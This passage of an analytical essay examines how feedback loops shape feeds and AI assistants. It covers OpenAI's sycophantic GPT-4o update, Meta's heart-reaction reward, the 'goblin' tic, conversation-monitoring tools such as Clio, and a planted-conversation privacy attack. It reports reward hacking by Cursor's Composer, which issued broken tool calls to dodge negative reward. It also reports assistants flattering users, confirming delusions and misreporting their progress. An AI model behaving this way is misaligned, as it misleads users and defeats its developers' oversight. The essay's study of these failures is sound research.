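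The crucial assumption is that people with extreme views like and share more. In one version of the formula, someone in the exact centre never does, someone one standard deviation away does so 39 per cent of the time on finding a suitable post, and someone two away does so 86 per cent of the time. As the process settles down, the model gives approximately

clicks on a kind of post ∝ (1 + η × μ) × supply of such posts

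where ∝ means "in proportion to" and μ is the share of clicks that lead to a like or share.

Suppose μ is 0.05 for moderate posts and 0.30 for extreme ones, and extreme posts make up 10 per cent of the supply. With η = 0, extreme posts get 10 per cent of clicks. With η = 10, each moderate post has a weight of 1.5 and each extreme post a weight of 4, so extreme posts get 0.4/(0.4 + 1.35), or 23 per cent of clicks. The platform has increased their share of clicks with no change in the supply.

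The model keeps the supply of posts fixed, so it leaves out how authors adapt. In the example, if authors notice what spreads and double the share of posts that are extreme to 20 per cent, those posts get 40 per cent of clicks. A test on a few readers would miss that further rise.

The model also places the truth at the centre of the line, so an extreme post is inaccurate by definition. Its prediction that a higher η increases misinformation would therefore not apply to a subject on which the moderate position was wrong. The prediction about polarization depends on extreme users reacting the most, which a platform can check in its own logs.

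Germano and colleagues compared the model's predictions with Italian and US surveys from around the time of Facebook's 2018 change. They checked whether political views changed more among Facebook users, or people who formed their opinions through the internet, than among everyone else. They conclude that the change contributed to ideological extremism and affective polarization.

Unlike the experiments, the surveys could pick up effects that came through authors, because the change reached the whole platform. But people weren't randomly assigned to use Facebook, so the comparison works only if users and non-users would otherwise have changed in the same way. Italy held a bitterly fought general election in March 2018, within weeks of the new formula. If the campaign had a greater effect on people who were often online, the estimate would include some of the campaign's effect. The change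 could also have affected non-users, who live among users and vote for the same parties, which would make the estimate too small. The surveys support the view that the 2018 change had some effect, but they are weak evidence of how large it was.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers should treat ranking as a selection environment. A ranker gives some messages more reach, people learn what spreads, and what they post gradually changes. This can happen even if ranked feeds persuade hardly anyone in the short run, so the null results from Facebook don't rule it out. Clementson makes a good case for measuring the supply of posts, but neither null nor positive results on persuasion give the argument much support, because it is compatible with both.

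Ranking can also make the mix of posts angrier through selection, without any author learning to be angrier. Suppose 90 calm authors and 10 angry ones each post once a day. If a third of the calm authors give up because nobody sees their posts, the share of posts by angry authors rises from 10 to 14 per cent. A study of learning would naturally follow only people who keep posting, so it would miss this change. Researchers also need to count the people who stop posting and those who start.

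There is good evidence that likes can teach people to express outrage, but only suggestive evidence that a platform's ranking has changed what a whole population posts. The European parties' complaints about Facebook are consistent with such a change, but they too lack a randomized comparison. Randomizing authors or whole regions would provide one. Outsiders can seldom do this, because a browser extension changes only its user's feed, and a custom feed on Bluesky changes what authors gain from a post only if many of their readers use it.

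## What the checks missed in assistants trained on user feedback

Developers can train an assistant directly on users' reactions, so the users who react influence how it writes to everybody, whereas likes on a social network influence millions of separate authors. The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from developers' own reports, which contain figures that outsiders could not have collected. However, the companies choose which cases to publish, and nobody else can rerun the analysis.

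### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In the year after launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For these updates, staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them and evaluate the resulting model. The April 2025 update included changes to user feedback, fresher data and memory, which lets ChatGPT use what it has stored about a person from earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

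One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Changes that pass testing separately can still cause a failure when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 10 points below a candid one, and two new changes each favour the flattering answer by 6 points. The candid answer still scores 4 points higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 2 points higher with both. Testing every pair of ten changes would take 45 training runs, but a team could learn much of the same from ten runs that each leave one change out of the final model. In the example, leaving out either change would make the candid answer score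 higher again. The team would still need a measure of flattery, and OpenAI's release process didn't include one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No obstacle to launch |
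| Expert testers | Long hands-on sessions with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI launched the update despite the unease of a few testers, because users had responded well to it in an A/B test. It has since called this the wrong decision. The test was not independent evidence for the update, because it counted thumbs ratings and OpenAI had just trained the model to get good ones. A model that had learned to flatter users would do well on that test, and a larger test would only have made the favourable result more precise.

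The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early usage, and by Sunday they could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

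*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a later New York Times article, gave more detail about the internal metrics, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. It reported that the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Engineers had built many candidate versions, and one called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

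The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review, in which case the problem was partly a failure of communication.

The two accounts also differ slightly on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges users had liked, while OpenAI blamed a combination of changes in its own post. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

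According to the newspaper, OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, but the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, as seems likely, the control group was already getting flattery, and the test could show only how much more HH flattered users.

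A direct test for sycophancy was feasible. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, Hill and Valentino-DeVries note, and OpenAI used its own for GPT-5. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, cites OpenAI's figures showing that sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to under 6 per cent in targeted tests, a drop of about 59 per cent or more. In early measurements of live use, the drop was 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for subscribers. The rough agreement between the targeted tests and live use suggests that an offline test can detect this behaviour once someone thinks to look for it.

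### Meta's "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar reward at Meta in much more detail, including its weights. Meta AI chatbot users can press on a reply and add a heart, which they do for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers chose this signal because people who sent hearts were more likely to be active in their second week. That is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may well both send hearts and keep using it.

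The team trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart, based on the reply and up to ten turns of conversation before it. The training data contained a million replies, 10 per cent of them with hearts so that the model had enough positive examples. The researchers then used this predictor as one of three reward models for training a larger chatbot, alongside one for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and one for safety, with a weight of 0.3. They trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on hearts and tested them on live users, with at least a million prompts per version.

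| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, offline | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations, offline | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain means 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The paper treats every prompt as independent, although the test randomized people, who usually send several prompts. The 28 per cent result would remain statistically significant with a design effect of nearly 9, but the 9.7 per cent result would lose significance at about 1.2. The helpfulness score of the most successful version fell by 16 per cent in the paper's table, although Han and colleagues write in their introduction that they raised the rate of hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

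That version also overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!". When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then did so again after each further message. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have received a heart, because people tend to send one at the end of a pleasant chat. Both versions trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The researchers had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with users returning, but the training produced a chatbot that cut conversations short.

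The farewells probably explain little of the 28 per cent gain. If a reply with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such replies from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would add only about 2 per cent to the total. Most of the gain presumably came from a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Some users will simply have enjoyed the warmer replies. But the predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

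Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the live change in hearts, which made it look like an excellent offline test. But none of those versions had been trained on the predictor, so the correlation couldn't show what would happen to one that was. Even after this training, the predictor correctly predicted that hearts would increase, but neither its score nor the live count of hearts showed what else would change.

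Han and colleagues found the farewells by reading replies, a method they admit does not scale. They recorded no visible reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended job better) in the middle version, because it didn't repeat itself absurdly, but its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. A simple count of common phrases would have revealed the drift at a lower weight.

Another Meta team later stopped using such predictors as direct rewards. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 versions of a model behind the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was higher engagement, so that was not an unintended objective, though its side effects could be. They found that thumbs-up ratings cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Users seldom reward a clarifying question, even when it leads to the answer they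 do reward, so the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over questions. It could also predict ratings accurately by recognizing the type of conversation, because some types get more positive reactions than others. The team kept predictions of thumbs-up and of continued conversation only to help choose training examples.

The team saw a different warning sign in version 12. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, but one trained on internal conversations scored them higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. In a seven-day live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats a wide gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65 per cent, as a sign that training has gone too far. This rule helps catch a model that scores well without pleasing users, but it would be less useful against flattery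 that users like and both reward models score highly.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction. If predicted heart reactions rise while predicted return visits fall, for example, staff can see which behaviour the model is exploiting and penalize it. The method can't reveal a harm that doesn't show up in any of those behaviours.

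### Tracing the goblins to a reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest published example of tracing a behaviour to its source. It describes how the company's models developed a harmless tendency to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. It showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the original rates.

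The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and this time the staff looked at where it occurred. ChatGPT then let users choose a personality, including a playful one called "Nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of all other responses. If the habit had come from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

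Next, the team checked whether training had rewarded the word. Using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they compared the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of other outputs for the same task. Comparing within a task matters because a request for a fairy tale may get both more goblins and higher scores than a request for a tax calculation. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with the creature words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

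That reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it didn't immediately explain the mentions of goblins elsewhere. The team therefore tracked the words during training with and without those instructions, and found that their use increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Developers also reuse a model's outputs as examples for later training. A search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

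OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress mentions of the creatures. Removing a reward doesn't remove the examples that a model has already written, so a company needs records of which model produced which training data.

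The evidence that the reward started the habit is good but not conclusive. Outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. A simple test would be to replace "goblin" with an ordinary word, leave the rest of the output alone and score it again. Another test, which would take more compute, would be to train two models that differ only in the reward. OpenAI reports neither. The reward model is also not always the source of a habit. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text their reward model scored, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was imitating emojis already present in the conversations.

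The same procedure could work for sycophancy: measuring it, finding where it is concentrated, comparing rewards within the same task, and looking for it outside the setting that was rewarded. Sycophancy would be much harder to measure, because a program can count mentions of goblins almost without error, but judging whether praise for a user's business plan is excessive requires judging the plan.

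### Coding assistants that train on live use

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a much faster loop at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's assistant, Composer, edits files and runs commands. The company collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, runs offline tests and deploys the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

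The researchers report two ways Composer learned to avoid negative rewards. Composer has to issue a tool call in the right format to read a file or run a command. The team originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so a broken call could never earn a negative reward, and Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking, and the rate of edits fell steeply.

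The team fixed the problem with the tool calls by counting them as failures. It noticed the missing edits through monitoring and changed the reward. Both problems came from how the reward treated something that didn't happen, which suggests it would be useful to check before any launch what score the assistant gets if it does nothing.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but it is uncertain whether the reward meets that condition. Programmers notice within minutes when code doesn't run, but someone whose bad business plan was praised may not object for months.

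A five-hour cycle also leaves no time for the long experiments described earlier. Cursor could deploy up to 144 versions in 30 days, so it needs to keep some users on a version from weeks ago to catch declines too small to notice between one version and the next.

The choice of live measure matters as much. Cursor also trains Tab, which suggests code as people type, on whether they accept its suggestions. One new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. But a model could also raise its acceptance rate by offering only the most obvious completions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports how many of the accepted characters stay in the code, which excludes suggestions that people accept and then delete. In Composer's A/B test, edits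 that persisted rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

More companies are getting the data for such feedback loops. On 24 April 2026, GitHub began training AI models on interactions with its Copilot assistant from users on individual plans who haven't opted out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*.

### Which methods carry over from feeds

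Most assistants change in distinct updates, unlike a feed, which changes whenever somebody opens it. Assistants are therefore easier to investigate, because a team can date a change in behaviour, run the old and new models on the same prompts, and go back to the old one. Cursor's practice shows this advantage may not last. Companies also change system prompts between updates, often without announcing it.

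Assistants have no equivalent of the reverse-chronological feed to use as a baseline. The usual substitute is the previous version, but that may already have the same fault, as GG did. A better baseline is a model trained the same way but without the suspected reward, like Meta's version with a weight of 0 on hearts, though only the developer can build one. Outsiders can compare several companies' assistants or score answers against a fixed standard, but neither method isolates the effect of user feedback.

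Because conversations are private, one person's chat seldom changes what another person reads. An ordinary A/B test on users therefore avoids most of the interference found in tests of feeds, and randomizing by cluster or region is rarely necessary. Holdbacks also work for assistants, though the versions still need separate training data if both learn from live feedback.

Even a clean A/B test can favour the worse assistant, because people change what they ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two assistants that help with emails. Both write a usable routine email 90 per cent of the time, but the better one usually writes an excellent email, which encourages people to bring it something harder. It succeeds on 70 per cent of difficult emails, and the other assistant on only 30 per cent. Over two rounds, the better assistant's success rate averages 81 per cent and the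 worse one's 87, because the worse one gets mostly easy requests. An assistant could therefore raise its live score by steering people towards easy tasks, much as a ranker can by making its audience more predictable.

Replaying the same prompts through both models would correctly identify the better assistant here, but it would miss the change in what people ask. The two methods measure different things, and Li recommends reporting the mix of requests and the success rate for each kind of task. OpenAI's replays of past conversations, described earlier, also miss changes in what people ask.

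Privacy seriously hinders outside auditors. They can't sample an assistant's conversations with other people the way they can sample public posts, and volunteers may be less willing to donate a conversation about their marriage than a list of videos. Tests with artificial users carry over better to assistants, if auditors test the product that people really use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. For half the conversations, research assistants pasted each message into the ChatGPT interface by hand. The other half went through the programming interface that auditors normally use.

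GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the programming interface as in the chat product, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction, so no simple correction would convert one result into the other. When the same programming interface was tested again two months later, the behaviour had reversed. With only 14 conversations per condition and moderate agreement between graders, the sizes of these differences are uncertain. Even so, an audit of an assistant needs to state its date and the interface tested, and it needs to be repeated.

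Memory makes a blank test account less representative. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general increase. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation wouldn't affect the next. This is good experimental practice, but it excludes effects that build up over months of use. Auditors can capture some of these effects by giving test accounts different stored memories, as YouTube's auditors gave sock puppets different histories.

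Feeds differ from person to person, but OpenAI was serving one default personality to 500 million people a week. Users noticed the April update's flattery within a weekend because it affected everyone. They would be slower to notice a flaw that appears only with certain users, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulation that a single model can learn to treat 2 per cent of its users differently. Because everyone shares one model, a few people's reactions also affect everybody. Hearts came mostly from emotional and personal chats, and the goblin reward applied to one personality, but the resulting habits can turn up in an answer about a spreadsheet. A team that adds a reward for one kind of conversation should measure its effects in all the others.

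## Searching live conversations for problems nobody named in advance

Nearly every method described so far requires someone to suspect a particular problem first. Someone has to think of outrage before anyone can build an outrage classifier, and OpenAI could count mentions of goblins only because a researcher had already noticed a few. To find behaviours nobody has thought to look for, developers of assistants have language models read large samples of real conversations and describe what happened, then look for descriptions that recur.

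A full search goes roughly like this:

1. Staff draw a random sample of recent conversations. They leave out users whose settings or contracts forbid it, and keep identifying details out of anything that people will read.
2. A language model reads each conversation and either answers an open question about it in a sentence or two, or rates it on a written scale.
3. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model gives each group a title and a summary.
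4. When a group looks worrying, the team writes a definition of the behaviour and estimates its prevalence in the random sample, correcting for the judge's errors.
5. The team compares the rate between model versions, dates and topics.
6. People label some of the conversations themselves, including ones that the model passed as harmless.

The open-ended question used to describe each conversation determines what the search can find. If the descriptions record only what the user asked for, a thousand conversations in which the assistant praised a bad business plan will all be grouped under "business planning". To reveal emergent objectives, the descriptions need to record what the assistant did and how the user responded.

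The random sample matters for the prevalence estimate. A team can find problems faster by selecting conversations that seem likely to contain them, as OpenAI does with a method called LASER, but the share of bad conversations in that selection is a poor estimate of the share in all traffic.

### Clio

Most of this work builds on Clio, a tool developed by Anthropic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Clio extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its topic, language and length. An embedding model converts each topic description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers, and the standard k-means algorithm groups similar descriptions into clusters. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, then reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and summary. Staff browse the clusters on a map, which they can colour by measures such as the share of requests that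 Claude refused. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Claude leaves private details out of its description of each conversation and its summary of each cluster. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model then removes any summary that still contains private information.

To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right category, compared with 5 per cent expected from guessing. This is good evidence that it can sort conversations by topic, but topics are much easier to recognize than the assistant's subtle habits.

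For safety work, Anthropic switches off Clio's minimum cluster size and final privacy check, and lets a few authorized staff trace results back to accounts. This revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, a spam operation in which no single conversation broke the rules. In October 2024, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to operate a computer, and then also ran Clio because it knew it couldn't anticipate every risk.

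Clio can also expose errors in classifiers that a company already uses. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the ratings with the existing safety classifiers' results for each cluster. The two mostly agreed, but the classifiers had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

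Clio is poor at finding rare behaviour. Suppose the assistant does something strange in one conversation in 10,000, and the system drops clusters of fewer than 50. Even if the algorithm puts every case in the same cluster, the sample needs about 500,000 conversations before that cluster is likely to survive. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent.

### The price of privacy

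Clio's layers of privacy protection have no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of the system, using artificial medical chats mixed with real public conversations. They planted chats designed to join a target chat's cluster and make the summary reveal private details. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the target chats, with almost no false results. The attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations.

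Nobody has shown that this attack works on Anthropic's live service, where an attacker might have to plant a huge number of conversations. But more people can now see the summaries. Anthropic has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in August 2026 it started a pilot that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude usage. Third-party auditors could not identify any user, but Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker who knows a study's design and plants conversations to suit it.

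Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. It requires that adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the probability of any result:

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, the probability can rise or fall by a factor of only about 1.1, apart from a tiny allowance δ (delta). *Urania* (2025) brought differential privacy to a pipeline like Clio's, partly by using only keywords that several conversations share.

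Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) dropped the embeddings in *CALLIOPE* and consider them a lossy step. A model writes a summary and a few keywords for each conversation. The program counts the keywords, adds random noise to the counts, and discards every keyword below a threshold. A model then proposes topics from the remaining keywords. In the researchers' own tests, this worked better than *Urania* when the privacy setting was strict.

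The threshold removes the rare words that might reveal a new problem. At the strictest setting it removes every keyword, and the model lists the same topics it would have listed without seeing any data. A company that wants both privacy and early warning probably needs a formally private version for publication and a more detailed one for a few safety staff.

### When the user's mood sours

People who get bad answers often become curt or repeat themselves. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used such changes to look for possible problems. OpenAI's reasoning models searched past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood had worsened, checked whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that could explain the change, and grouped the diagnoses into themes.

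Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates. Suppose the mood worsens in 5 per cent of conversations, and 2 per cent of those contain a violation, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. Reviewers would then find 20 violations in 1,000 conversations where the mood worsened, and 10 in 1,000 of the others. But the conversations where the mood worsened would contain only about a tenth of all violations, because they make up only 5 per cent of conversations. Reviewers can use drops in mood, like complaints, to decide where to look for problems, but not to estimate how common those problems are.

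Some of the problems would have been hard to find any other way. In one conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, then contradicted itself about its progress while the user waited for hours. In another, a user gave ambiguous instructions for an Excel macro and got code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user wrote back that the data was gone. In eight consecutive messages, ChatGPT asked another user whether to continue. A reward for longer conversations could produce this behavior, though Sheahan did not trace its cause.

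The method also found that GPT-5 made fewer untrue statements than GPT-4o but was less colloquial, and that GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. This is a reassuring check on the method, although users and OpenAI's own tests had already identified these differences.

On a test set labelled by human experts, newer judge models rated the severity of problems more accurately, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. GPT-5 also had the best balance between finding real problems and avoiding false alarms. Bad behaviour is rarer in real traffic than in the test set, so a larger share of the judges' flags would be wrong in live use.

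This progress is a reason to search old conversations again whenever a better judge comes out, as far as retention rules allow. It also makes trends harder to interpret, since a better judge finds more problems in the same conversations. As with outrage classifiers, a team that changes judges should run both the old and the new one on the same fixed set of conversations.

### What Sharma and colleagues found in 1.5 million conversations

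A search that relies on unhappy users will miss harm that people enjoy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead had models rate conversations for specific risks, whatever the user's mood. Their sample was about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

The researchers looked for "disempowerment". They counted a conversation as disempowering if it makes people's beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't truly theirs, or leads them to act against their own values. A transcript seldom shows what somebody's values are, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each.

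Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233 for each type of distortion, from none to severe. It then described the behaviour it had found, and the researchers clustered the descriptions with Clio's methods. Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the research:

| Type of potential | What counts as severe | Conversations |
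|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms delusions or supplies invented information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

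In one cluster of severe cases, Claude agreed for 30 to 50 exchanges or more that a user was the target of organized surveillance, and treated technical glitches as proof. Claude much more often validated a false belief the user already held than invented one, and the user built on each confirmation. Most of the conversations with reality distortion escalated this way, so a test that grades a single reply could easily miss the pattern.

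The researchers also rated four conditions that might make users more susceptible. Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment, dependence on Claude, and treating it as an authority were rarer. Distortion was generally more common when these conditions were more severe.

The reliability of the rates depends on how accurately Opus judged the conversations. One person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched 74 per cent of them exactly and was within one level on 96 per cent. But Opus rated only about 1,140 conversations, or 1 per cent of those it judged, as severe reality distortion. If it had wrongly rated 1 per cent of harmless conversations as severe, false alarms alone would have produced nearly the whole figure. Fifty hand-labelled conversations can't rule out an error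 rate that low. The rates could also be too low, because Haiku's screening removed about 12 per cent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on some scale. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. The clusters are better evidence that the behaviour exists than the table is of how common it is.

#### Ratings and regret

To gauge users' opinions, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. A company that trained an assistant on these ratings alone would risk teaching it to produce more such conversations. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

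Some transcripts contained signs that users had acted on what Claude told them. In the December sample, these signs appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations for reality distortion and 0.018 per cent for action distortion. People had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then come back to write things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the feedback data, conversations with these signs got far fewer thumbs-up than average.

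This reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judge often identified these cases by the user's regret, and someone who has just expressed regret will naturally give a poor rating. The exception is more revealing, since users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still rated their conversations better than average. A delayed rating can therefore detect a message that the user regrets sending, but not a delusion that the user still holds.

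#### The trend over a year

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers also used the rated conversations to look for a trend. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion increased between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had been released shortly before, but the share rose gradually over several months, whereas a change in the model alone should have caused a sudden jump.

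More people were discussing sensitive subjects by then, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different users may have been leaving ratings. Better models could even raise the rate by making fewer simple errors. If 40 of every 100 rated conversations are complaints about such errors and 5 are risky, halving the errors removes 20 complaints and raises the risky share from 5 to 6.25 per cent, with no additional risky conversations. Running the same set of old prompts through each version of Claude would show how much of the trend came from the model.

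#### Testing the preference model

Developers seldom train on raw ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested an Anthropic preference model (also called a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wanted to know whether it would encourage disempowering replies.

They generated 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers then used "best-of-N" sampling, in which the preference model selects the highest-scoring of N answers. They raised N from 1 to 32 to see whether disempowering answers became more or less common. An increase would mean that the preference model tended to score them higher than other answers.

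The rate hardly changed. The raters had seemed to prefer such answers, but the preference model evidently neither rewarded nor penalized them. The grader sometimes gave different verdicts on answers with no apparent difference, and this noise could have hidden a small effect. Choosing among 32 answers is also weaker optimization than a full training run, where a slight preference has many more chances to accumulate.

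### Crises and flattery in live use

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The message count for suicide also includes less explicit signs. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of 800 million weekly users from the same month. At that figure, 0.07 per cent would be about 560,000 people and 0.15 per cent about 1.2 million. Some people are counted in more than one row. OpenAI warns that false alarms affect any count of rare behaviour, and says that its estimates may change materially.

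Any population as large as ChatGPT's users includes many people in crisis, so the figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. To find out whether it did, OpenAI has to look at the replies. The company estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the subject, but it doesn't say how common they were in live use before the update. Clinicians judging whether replies were acceptable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so even their judgments are a somewhat imprecise standard.

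These rates also can't be compared with the 1 in 300 for severe vulnerability on Claude. Someone who has 20 troubled conversations in a week counts once in a weekly tally of users but 20 times in a tally of conversations, and the two companies define distress differently.

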